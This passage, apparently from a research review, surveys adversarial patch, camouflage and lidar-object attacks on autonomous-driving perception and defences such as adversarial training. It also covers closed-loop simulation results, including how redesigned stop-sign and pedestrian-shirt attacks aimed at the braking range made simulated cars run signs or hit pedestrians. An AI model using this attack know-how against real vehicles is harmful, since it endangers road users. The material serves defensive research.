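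Both parts of the training attack were necessary. Faster R-CNN trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than the undefended detector, and below 2 against both textures. Adding the small global changes raised the AdvPatch score to 72.8 and the texture scores to about 20 to 25. Choosing the most sensitive squares accounted for most of the remaining gain against textures. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's side reduced the AdvTexture score from 50.8 to 24.6, perhaps because the larger patches destroyed too much of each object for the detector to learn from.

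On clean images, PBCAT lost 0.8 points on Inria and gained 6.1 on the synthetic images, but these tests are probably too easy to show how much the training harms detection. The recipe of Li, Chen and Hu lost only 0.3 points on Inria, although it cut Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on COCO by about a quarter. PBCAT was also trained on COCO, and its developers acknowledge a slight drop in clean accuracy but give no clean COCO score. So we don't know how many distant pedestrians or small signs the detector misses when nobody is attacking it.

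There is little physical evidence. PBCAT tested its detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, supplied by the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams. The detector found the people in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them, but the paper gives no figures. The clothes were not designed against PBCAT, so this was only a transfer test. In the digital tests, PBCAT scored 90.9 and 86.3 against two patches made using an ordinary Faster R-CNN, compared with 77.6 against the adaptive AdvPatch.

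### ARMOR: random patches when data are scarce

PBCAT trained on 118,000 images, whereas *ARMOR* deals with a setting where only a few hundred are available. Its main dataset has 843 frames from a fixed camera above a side street, 780 of them for training, and the attacker puts a printed patch on the roof of a car. The researchers first tried adversarial fine-tuning, including the method of Zhang and Wang, but abandoned it as unstable and don't report its scores.

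ARMOR trains on random patches instead of using an inner maximization to find adversarial ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, it blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a patch of random pixels in the middle of each car. After training on these images alone, YOLO v3 classified any area that wasn't black as a car, so a last phase adds the original images back in. This removed most of the false detections.

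The table shows the detector's average confidence on real cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting a detection:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Patch built on the original, undefended detector | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Patch built with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch, built on the undefended detector | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Defences that instead clean up the image before detection scored no more than 0.30 in the third test. The patch used against them was built on the fine-tuned detector without the clean-up step, so a fully adaptive attack might have lowered their scores further.

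The average was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so some cars still went undetected. The researchers also varied the defence-aware attack in five ways. The strongest, which started from a random pattern, reduced the average to 0.48, which is about the detection threshold.

Random patches contributed less than the masked backgrounds. On their own, they raised confidence under the defence-aware attack from 0.14 to 0.25, while training on masked images raised it to 0.59. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that training on random noise gives little protection against optimized changes. The reliance on masked backgrounds also makes ARMOR hard to apply to a car's camera, where the background is more useful. A pole and a junction may help a detector recognise a distant stop sign, and nobody has tested how well detectors recognise such signs after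 training without backgrounds.

The printed-patch trial used a real car in the same street but tested only a transfer patch. A second trial used palm-sized toy cars to create motion blur. Under attack, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59 and the fine-tuned detector's was 0.23. Without a patch, ARMOR's was 0.65 and the fine-tuned detector's was 0.95. The loss in performance on unpatched images was small when the images were familiar but large when they were blurred, which is worrying for any use where objects move quickly.

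### REIN-EAD: a camera that looks again

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, let the detector collect more views before it outputs a result. Their system, REIN-EAD, combines features from successive images and learns where to move the camera next. The idea is that a patch optimized to work from many angles will still be weaker from some. REIN-EAD is also trained on patches prepared in advance with PGD, so it doesn't rely on movement alone.

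They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA on 41 vehicle models, with a patch on the vehicle's side covering 25% of its box in the first view. The camera could move up to 60° to either side and between 5° and 35° above the horizontal. The scores are average precision over ten IoU thresholds. EoT optimizes a patch over many views, and UAP uses one pattern for all vehicles:

| Defence | Clean | EoT | UAP | AdvCaT |
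|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| LGS (smooths sharp detail) | 80.3 | 74.7 | 57.8 | 51.3 |
| PatchZero (finds and blanks out patches), trained on noise patches | 80.7 | 62.4 | 49.2 | 37.9 |
| PatchZero, trained on adversarial patches | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

The adversarial training in the fourth row applies to the part of PatchZero that finds patches, not to the object detector, so these results don't show how REIN-EAD would compare with a detector trained like PBCAT. The training helped against noisy patterns but hardly at all against camouflage.

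These attacks may also not have been adaptive. They targeted the YOLO detector, and Yang and colleagues report attacks on the whole defended system only for faces and for a 3D object classification task. In the 3D task, the success rate of attacks against REIN-EAD rose from 4.3% with the strongest ordinary white-box attack to 29.0% with an adaptive one. Against a classifier trained with the method of Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, it rose from 7.3% to 59.8%. A similar increase in CARLA would remove much of REIN-EAD's apparent immunity, though REIN-EAD might still outperform the other defenses.

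The results also don't show how much the movement itself contributes to vehicle detection. For faces, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a single view, 77% against pooled views from random camera movements, 31% against a network trained to combine the views, and 11% against an earlier version that also learned where to look.

This test uses CARLA, a driving simulator, but does not simulate driving. The camera moves only to get a better view of a vehicle, and no planner brakes or steers in response. A car approaching a junction can't swing 60° around an object before deciding whether to stop, so REIN-EAD would have to work with the views the car gets as it moves, which are mostly from straight ahead. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, also used CARLA to render patches on trucks and then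 examined the detector's output. Other simulations test how stop-sign and clothing attacks affect the vehicle's behaviour.

### Distances and angles

PBCAT gives no distances or angles for its four videos, and REIN-EAD gives the angles but not the distance. ARMOR's main camera is fixed above the street, so its footage doesn't show a car growing from a few pixels to full size, as a driver would see it.

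Tests with printed traffic signs often state distances, and the distances are short. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), which presents an attack on sign classifiers, reports photographs of printed signs taken from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. The signs were printed on A4 paper, so they were at most 21 centimetres wide. A sign of that width seen from 1.5 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre road sign seen from about 5.4 metres.

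*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested its defence on photographs of a real speed-limit sign with two printed bars, taken at four distances from 76 to 458 centimetres. This defence is not adversarial training of a detector. Four classifiers trained with it were right in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 for the ordinary versions. The attack was again a transfer attack, and the study did not test adaptive attacks.

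Both sets of photographs were taken at distances well under the 15 metres or so that a car needs to stop from 30 mph, and results at 5 metres can't be assumed to hold at 30 metres. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a 40-centimetre patch on a pedestrian's shirt is only 13 pixels wide at 30 metres, and blur would probably weaken its pattern. But the pedestrian is also a small object at that distance, and robust detectors lost the most on small objects. To find out which effect matters more, researchers would have to film patched and unpatched pedestrians over the whole braking range and run both an ordinary and a patch-trained detector on the footage.

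## Tests on recorded driving data

Recorded drives cover longer distances than the printed-sign tests, and researchers can run an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on the same footage. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, using networks that estimate the distance to the car ahead, at up to 80 metres. They also tested a detector on still images of stop signs.

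### openpilot and the car ahead

openpilot is open-source driver-assistance software from the company Comma.ai. Its network, Supercombo, takes camera images and outputs lane lines, a planned path and the distance to the car ahead. That distance is a single number rather than a box, but making a nearby car seem far away can be as dangerous as hiding it.

Chen and colleagues altered only the part of each frame that shows the car ahead. They used four attacks, which were random (Gaussian) noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CAP-Attack (which updates a patch from frame to frame as the car moves). They retrained Supercombo separately on each attack's dataset of 9,600 video frames, and also on a mix of the same size with 2,400 frames from each attack.

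The error is the distance estimated from the attacked frame minus the distance estimated from the clean one, so a positive error means the car ahead seems too far away. These are the mean errors in metres, before and after mixed training:

| Attack | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 → 0.25 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.03 → −0.02 | 0.14 → −43.04 |
| FGSM | 18.34 → 4.17 | 4.25 → 1.61 | 3.92 → 1.41 | 4.65 → 0.16 |
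| Auto-PGD | 34.45 → 5.84 | 8.43 → 2.91 | 8.11 → 3.42 | 8.49 → 1.47 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 → 4.89 | 6.73 → 2.39 | 6.42 → 2.86 | 6.83 → 0.79 |

Under Auto-PGD, an average error would make a car 15 metres ahead seem 49 metres away before adversarial training and 21 metres away after it. Repairing each image with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, reduced the error slightly further, to 4.98 metres. Adversarial training adds no delay, but the repair took one to two seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 metres.

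The improvement is probably exaggerated. Training on Gaussian noise alone, usually a weak defence, reduced the Auto-PGD error within 20 metres to 7.43 metres, while training on FGSM reduced it only to 16.83 metres. The training and test frames seem to come from the same pool of attacked frames, which were generated against the original network, so almost any retraining could make the attacks less effective. Selecting frames at random from video can also put nearly identical frames in the training and test sets.

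### The error of −43 metres

The figure of −43.04 metres means that a car 70 metres ahead would seem to be 27 metres ahead. Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d. If the car ahead were standing at the end of a queue and the approaching car were travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), stopping within 70 metres would take 2.9 m/s², which is firm braking. Stopping within 27 metres would take 7.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop and could cause a collision from behind. If both cars were moving at 20 metres per second, a planner that keeps a two-second gap would need 40 metres, so it would slow down although it had 30 metres to spare.

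openpilot depends on this estimate. When *Lao Siji* (2026) retrained openpilot's network for simulated driving, it kept the estimates for the car ahead close to the original ones, partly because the surrounding software relies on them.

However, the retrained network probably does not make such a large error. Gaussian noise was the weakest of the four attacks, yet the three stronger ones produced errors of only 0.16 to 1.47 metres at the same range. The next most negative of the 64 distance errors that Chen and colleagues list for the retrained networks is −1.43. They conclude that mixed training improves accuracy at close range and harms it further away, but a general loss at long range should also appear under the other attacks. A misprint, or a test set with very few frames in that range, would explain the figure at least as well.

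The results include no row for unattacked frames. The Gaussian row is the nearest substitute, since the noise hardly affected the original network, and the errors in that row stay within 0.25 metres up to a range of 60 metres. Even a row for unattacked frames might not show the loss of accuracy. If errors are measured against the retrained network's own estimates on clean frames, its error on those frames is zero by definition, however wrong the estimates are. To measure the loss, researchers would have to compare both networks' estimates with a measured distance, such as one from radar.

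Adversarial training need not make distance estimates much worse. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) used attacks that alter a limited number of pixels to train networks that estimate depth from a single camera. They report better robustness and little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

### Stop signs and false alarms

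For stop signs, Chen and colleagues retrained the detector YOLOv8 on 416 attacked images per training set. RP2, a method for designing stickers that work from different distances and angles, took the place of CAP-Attack. The scores below are percentages, and mAP50 is mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Training | mAP50, FGSM | Precision, FGSM | Recall, FGSM | mAP50, Auto-PGD | Recall, Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
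| Ordinary | 72.65 | 89.74 | 61.04 | 95.09 | 89.34 |
| RP2 only | 40.78 | 67.01 | 60.40 | 88.13 | 87.56 |
| Mixed attacks | 88.63 | 98.14 | 95.19 | 87.90 | 97.64 |

The detector trained only on RP2 attacks did much worse under FGSM than the one trained ordinarily. Precision fell by almost 23 points while recall hardly changed, so most of the additional damage seems to come from detecting stop signs that weren't there rather than missing real ones.

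Mixed training raised recall under both attacks. Under Auto-PGD, it also lowered mAP50 by 7 points, so comparing mAP50 alone would make the detector that missed more signs look better.

The attacks on sign detection may have been weak. The original detector found 89.3% of signs under Auto-PGD but only 63.1% under random noise, which should be the weaker attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD has less effect when there is only one class to detect. A poorly chosen attack objective or a much larger budget for the random noise could also explain the result.

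Chen and colleagues do not report scores on clean images for the adversarially trained sign detectors either. Their detectors trained with another defence, contrastive learning, scored at least 99.3% mAP50 on clean images. Contrastive learning trains the network to produce similar features for different versions of the same image.

### Objects that hide cars from lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and a lidar detector uses the resulting cloud of points to place 3D boxes around objects. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that hides a car from such a detector when placed on the roof like luggage, using the same shape for every car. They inserted it into recorded KITTI scenes by computing where the laser beams would hit it.

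The object hid 77.3% of the cars that the detector PIXOR had previously found. A car counted as hidden if no predicted box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7, so some "hidden" cars may still have had a less accurate box that a planner could use.

For adversarial training, Tu and colleagues changed the object's shape by one step for each update of the detector, and started again from a random shape every 30 steps. They also trained a detector on random shapes without any optimization. Then they optimized new objects against the defended detectors, which makes this an adaptive test. The table gives the share of cars hidden by an object of any shape, by a slightly altered couch and by a slightly altered canoe:

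| Training | Any shape | Couch | Canoe | Clean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 68.6% | 59.5% | 74.37 |
| Random roof objects | 14.4% | 12.4% | 19.6% | 74.92 |
| Adversarial roof objects | 10.8% | 5.6% | 18.7% | 73.97 |

Training with random objects gave most of the protection and slightly raised clean accuracy. Few cars in the training data carry anything on the roof, so the ordinary detector had little chance to learn to recognize cars that do. Even before optimization, a couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars and a canoe hid 26.9%. Training with random objects could therefore make ordinary driving safer, though clean average precision on KITTI would hardly show the benefit. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) found that adversarial objects optimized on KITTI recordings also worked in scenes from CARLA.

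### Shifted lidar points

Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, instead moved individual lidar points by up to 10 centimetres. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and their own balanced version, which weights the losses on clean and attacked examples. These are the mAP scores on KITTI for four of the eight detectors:

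| Detector | Clean: ordinary | Clean: adversarial | Clean: balanced | Attacked: ordinary | Attacked: adversarial | Attacked: balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 67.22 | 64.69 | 65.16 | 4.90 | 47.16 | 44.94 |
| PointRCNN | 72.62 | 70.94 | 72.27 | 10.49 | 38.36 | 35.24 |
| SECOND | 69.64 | 65.62 | 70.35 | 49.30 | 84.99 | 77.27 |
| PDV | 75.91 | 71.65 | 74.34 | 46.77 | 87.61 | 76.61 |

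Adversarial training lowered clean mAP from 72.1 to 70.2, averaged over all eight detectors, while the balanced version raised it slightly to 72.4. The 1.9-point loss from standard adversarial training is small compared with the losses for the image detectors in earlier sections.

The scores on attacked data are less reliable. After adversarial training, SECOND scored 19 points higher on attacked data than on clean data, so the attack was helping it, possibly because the attack uses the true boxes to move the points. The pattern of movement then contains information about where the boxes are, and a detector trained on such data can learn to use it.

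The attack is also weak against detectors like SECOND and PDV, which divide space into small cells called voxels and average the points in each. Averaging gives all points in a voxel the same gradient, so the attack moves them together. SECOND kept 70.8% of its clean mAP under the direct attack, but only 48.1% when Zhang and colleagues used point movements designed against a different network. The gains for PointPillars and PointRCNN are more believable, because the original attack nearly disabled both.

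Training on added points instead of moved ones failed badly for two detectors. One of them, PointRCNN, saw its clean mAP fall from 72.62 to 36.93 and its score under the point-adding attack fall from 56.80 to 30.35.

Newer detectors still need a defence. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recent models were as vulnerable as older ones. With the same 10-centimetre limit, an attack in *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) reduced PointPillars' mAP on KITTI to 10.6% of its clean value.

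### Combining cameras and lidar

Adding a camera to a lidar detector can make it easier to fool. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) added a colour pattern to the roof object and tested a camera-lidar detector on recordings from a fleet of self-driving cars. The attack succeeded on 49.8% of cars, either by hiding the car or by creating a false box elsewhere. An object optimized against the camera input alone worked almost as well, but one optimized against the lidar input alone succeeded on only 15.3%.

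Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate to 15.0%. Adding layers that smooth out noise in the image features reduced it to 10.8%, while average precision on unattacked data fell only from 84.64 to 83.97. The combined defence cut the share of hidden cars from 43.2% to 3.6%, but the share of attacks that created false boxes fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Many of the false boxes were far away. The detector matches image features to lidar points, and a small misalignment can attach an object's features to a point well behind it.

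The loss was much larger in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020). They trained a camera-lidar version of YOLOv4 on attacks that changed every image pixel by up to 2 levels. On recordings from Waymo's cars, clean mAP fell from 36.1 to 20.0. The detector also became less robust to attacks on its lidar input and to all but the strongest image attacks. Looser boxes account for part of the loss, since in one example the box is far larger than the car inside it.

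Restricting the training attacks to the areas inside cars' bounding boxes reduced clean accuracy less. On KITTI, clean mAP fell from 47.8 to 44.1 with these attacks and to 41.1 with attacks on the whole image. Tu and colleagues restricted the attacker further, to a single object on a car's roof, which may be why their detector lost so little accuracy.

### Camera-only 3D detectors

Many recent camera systems combine several views into a top-down map of the scene and detect objects in that map. *SABER* (2025) attacked one such detector, BEVDet, by inserting patterned objects near vehicles in nuScenes driving recordings. As a defense, the researchers replaced 10% of the training data with PGD images at ε = 8 and fine-tuned the detector for two epochs. Its mAP with the objects present rose from 16.1 to 17.6, while its clean mAP fell from 30.9 to 28.4. The researchers had optimized the objects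 on the undefended detector, so an adaptive attack, optimized on the defended one, could remove this small gain.

Training on the attack itself appears far more effective. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered a whole car in an adversarial pattern, using images rendered in CARLA. The average precision of BEVFormer, another camera detector, fell from 61.8 to 19.1 and returned to 61.5 after fine-tuning on 500 images of the camouflaged car. A smaller version recovered less. Its average precision was 72.1 on the normally painted car and 28.5 on the camouflaged one, and fine-tuning raised it to 47.9.

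These tests used the same camouflage as the training, so they don't show whether a new pattern would fool the retrained networks. Lyu and colleagues also don't report how the retrained networks score on cars without the camouflage. One network that maps vehicles from above scored higher on the camouflaged car after retraining (61.4) than on the normally painted one before it (50.9), so some of the recovery may come from extra training on CARLA images.

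### Why replayed data cannot show the outcome

In all these tests, the network's output has no effect on what the car sees next. Suppose a car is following another at 15 metres, both at 30 mph, and an attack makes the gap appear to be 49 metres. If the software accelerates at 1 m/s² for three seconds, the gap shrinks to 10.5 metres. The attacked area then fills more of the image, and the error may grow, since Chen and colleagues found the largest errors at close range. In the recording, the human driver keeps the original distance, so the error cannot build up in this way.

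A car can also recover from a detection error. If it brakes because the gap seems too short, it will drop back, get a different view and perhaps speed up again. Researchers could run a tracker and planner on recorded frames and count the braking commands, but the planner would compute each command from the human driver's recorded position and speed. The count would therefore not show whether the car recovered or another car hit it from behind.

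Recordings of careful driving also contain few of the situations that come just before a crash. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested openpilot in a simulator, where the car reacts to openpilot's output. The attacked car kept closing in on the car ahead, and at about 2 metres openpilot could no longer detect it through the camera.

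## Driving simulations of evasion attacks

Driving simulators allow closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what it sees next. In the most detailed such study of evasion attacks, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, published attacks never made the simulated car run a stop sign. That result depends on the detector's range, the tracker, the brakes and the kind of object the attacker hides.

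### Filmed detection rates in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues put their full-size printed signs at the roadside, where a car would pass them, whereas earlier tests had filmed signs by moving straight towards them. They divided the approach into nine stretches and measured each detection rate on at least 400 frames.

The simulator supplies the sign's true position in every frame, and the test program passes it to the tracker with a probability equal to the detection rate measured on the real road. If a detector found the printed sign in 40% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, the simulated tracker receives it in about 40% of frames at that distance. This method avoids computer-drawn signs, which may affect a detector differently from printed ones. The rest of the software was a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. Each test had 10 runs from different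 starting positions.

The study covered five pairs of attack and detector. RP2 is the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, SIB comes from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and FTE is an attack from 2022. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine stretches. The middle column gives the same average for an unaltered sign, calculated from the published rates.

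| Attack and detector | Missed, attacked sign | Missed, unaltered sign | Attacked signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| SIB on YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the attacks' apparent success at the component level came from frames in which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. YOLO v2 never detected an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, but the average success rate includes every attacked frame beyond that distance as a success. RP2 raised the share of missed frames by only about 5 percentage points, and the most effective attack, FTE on YOLO v5, raised it by 15.

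The zeros in the last column probably don't hold at every speed. Wang and colleagues list them for 25, 30 and 35 mph, but a later comparison in the same paper includes only cases in which the car never ran an unaltered stop sign. That comparison leaves out YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, so the car evidently ran some unaltered signs in those cases. If adversarial training shortened a detector's range to that of YOLO v2, the car could run unaltered stop signs.

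### Missed frames and braking distance

A car braking hard, at 6 m/s², needs 15 metres to stop from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. The tracker must have a record of the sign by the time the car is that distance away. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) defines H as the number of consecutive detections that opens a record and R as the number of consecutive misses that deletes it. An attack can therefore succeed by preventing the tracker from opening a record or by making it delete one.

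If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses R given consecutive frames is p to the power R. YOLO v3 had a miss rate of 0.096 under the SIB attack between 15 and 20 metres. YOLO v5 had a miss rate of about 0.98 between 20 and 35 metres under a redesigned version of the FTE attack, described below.

| Miss rate p | R = 6 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.096 | 0.00008% | practically zero |
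| 0.98 | 89% | 45% |

The chance of a long run of misses also depends on the number of frames. At 20 frames per second, a car at 30 mph moves 0.67 metres per frame, so it gets only seven frames between 20 and 15 metres. With a miss rate of 0.096, the chance of at least six misses in a row over those frames is only about 1.5 in a million. At 35 mph, the car gets about 19 frames between 35 and 20 metres, and with a miss rate of 0.98, the chance of at least six misses in a row is over 99%.

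A tracker with R = 40 is much safer only if it has already opened a record of the sign. In that case, even an attack that worked in every frame from 45 metres onwards could not make it delete the record before the car reached the 20-metre braking point, because 40 frames at 35 mph cover 31 metres. If there is no record yet, the tracker must first detect the sign in four frames in a row (H = 4). With a miss rate of 0.98, the chance of this is less than one in five million for any given four frames, so the sign would almost certainly never reach the planner.

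Even without an attack, the car can fail to open a record of the sign. YOLO v3 detected the unaltered sign in 80.1% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in only 11.8% between 25 and 30. At 35 mph, the car gets about six frames in the nearer range, which gives it about a 58% chance of four detections in a row. Otherwise, it would reach its braking point without a record. This is consistent with the omission of YOLO v3 at 35 mph from the later comparison. A modest loss of clean accuracy just before the braking point could therefore greatly affect whether the car stops.

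### Attacks aimed at the critical range

Wang and colleagues then developed SysAdv, a different method of generating the pattern. Earlier attacks optimized the pattern over many image sizes, chosen uniformly. But a sign's width in pixels is proportional to 1/D, where D is its distance from the car. When a car approaches at constant speed, the sign therefore appears small for much longer than it appears large, and the number of frames at size s is proportional to 1/s².

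SysAdv samples the sign's width in pixels, s, in proportion to 1/s² rather than uniformly. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide appears 25 pixels wide at 30 metres, 50 at 15 metres and 100 at 7.5 metres. Uniform sampling between 25 and 100 pixels would take only a third of its samples from the stretch between 30 and 15 metres, although the car spends two thirds of the approach there.

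It also restricts the sizes to the system-critical range, which starts where the detector first detects an unaltered sign. Covering fewer sizes makes it easier to find a pattern that works. In a purely simulated test of RP2, a pattern optimized for signs of 30 to 100 pixels hid the sign in 81.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, while one optimized for 30 to 416 pixels hid it in 1.0%.

These are the shares of runs in which the car ran the sign, again using detection rates from filmed, printed signs:

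| Attack, detector and speed | Original | New size sampling | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

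With both changes, the average violation rate rose from zero to about 72%. The first row shows that an overall miss rate is a poor guide to how the car will drive. The new sampling raised RP2's average success against YOLO v2 only from 71.2% to 74.2%, yet the car went from never running the sign to running it nine times out of ten. Most of the increase in the attack's success came 10 to 20 metres from the sign, just before the car had to brake.

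Lower speed gave the car some protection. At 25 mph it needs only about 10 metres to stop, so it can still respond to a sign it detects from fairly close. The redesigned FTE pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and the car stopped every time. The 10% in the table comes from a smoother version of the pattern, which worked better at close range.

All of these attacks were white-box. An attacker who has the detector's weights could also estimate the braking distance and tracker settings, and would have little reason to use a pattern that works mainly at 40 metres.

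### Different brakes, pedestrians and a traffic cone

The original attacks were not harmless in every set-up. Wang reports how often the car ran the sign at 35 mph with YOLO v5 and different tracker and brake settings:

| Detections to open a record, misses to delete it | Original FTE, braking at 3.4 m/s² | Original FTE, 6.0 m/s² | Redesigned FTE, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned FTE, 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
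| 4, 6 (Apollo) | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 5 (Autoware) | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| 4, 40 (a research tracker) | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The original attack caused violations only when the car braked gently. A longer memory did not protect against the redesigned attack, which is what the calculation above would suggest.

Braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph takes 36 metres, and between 35 and 40 metres YOLO v5 detected even an unaltered sign in only 25.3% of frames. So the tracker would rarely have started tracking the sign in time, with or without an attack. The results include no gentle-braking runs without an attack, so it isn't clear how many of the violations the original attack caused.

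The original attack on pedestrians worked with the ordinary settings. Wang and colleagues used a T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer, which they added digitally to real video, so this part of the study is less physical than the tests with printed signs. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one:

| Speed | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
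|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

On average, the original pattern led to collisions in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. The study's main claim, that existing attacks have no effect on the whole system, therefore applies only to stop signs, with firm braking and a detector that normally finds the sign in time. The collision results don't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of the collisions with YOLO v2 might have happened without the pattern.

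Another experiment in Wang's dissertation compared an ordinary traffic cone with one reshaped so that both the camera detector and the lidar detector in Apollo would miss it. In 100 simulated runs, the car crashed into the reshaped cone every time and never into the ordinary one. Checking the camera against lidar did not help, because the attack was designed to fool both.

Some attacks also target the tracker and do not need a long series of missed detections. Wang describes one, ControlLoc, that makes the detector report a vehicle's box in a shifted position for a few frames. The tracker then keeps moving its record of the vehicle in the wrong direction, even after the detector has recovered. Another, SlowTrack, creates so much work for the detector and tracker that the car reacts late. It caused crashes in 70% of simulated runs, compared with 30% for earlier attacks that slowed only the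 detector.

### GPS rules and safety controllers in CARLA

Newer tests have used complete driving programs, called agents, that other researchers built for the CARLA simulator. Many of these agents have no separate object detector and instead use a network that turns camera images into a short planned path or directly into steering and braking. The attacks in these tests are mostly designed to disturb that network or create false objects, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks that hide a sign or pedestrian.

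Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. They had the weights of each agent's network but did not change or attack the rest of its software. A patch designed to make the car stop worked on all three agents. In tests on one agent, neither a patch of random noise nor an adversarial patch made without correcting for the simulator's lighting had any effect. Wong and colleagues turned off realistic lighting on the successful patches, which made the attacks somewhat easier.

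In the steering attacks, the patches changed the direction the networks output but did not push the cars out of their lanes. One of the agents, TCP, has a rule that replaces the network's direction with the direction of the next GPS route point when the two differ too much. With this rule switched off, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. The rule alone made steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. Another agent, NEAT, has a similar rule, but switching it off was not enough for the attack to succeed. NEAT's controller, which turns the planned path into steering commands, probably smoothed out the change.

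The GPS rule probably offered no protection against stopping because it checks only direction, and a car stopped on an empty road still points the right way. The rule would also fail to catch a missed stop sign, since driving straight through a junction is usually consistent with the route.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two agents that combine cameras with lidar. They altered only the camera images. One attack added blur like that caused when sound waves disturb a camera's image stabilizer. A second added coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. A third made small pixel-level changes, with ε of 4 or 8, designed to make detectors report ghost objects.

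CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that finishes the route but does both once scores 42. These are some of the scores on a 1,130-metre route in dense traffic:

| Change to camera images | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
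| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8), every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Ghost objects (ε = 8), every 11th frame | 60 | 42 |
| Strong interference, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Strong interference, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

With continuous blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Its lidar worked normally throughout. Even blur in every 11th frame, about twice a second, led to two collisions. A tracker should easily follow objects through intermittent attacks like this, but these networks predict a path from the current sensor data.

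Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the network's commands when they seem unsafe. The same controller made the car drive slowly and stop unnecessarily in normal conditions, so even without an attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

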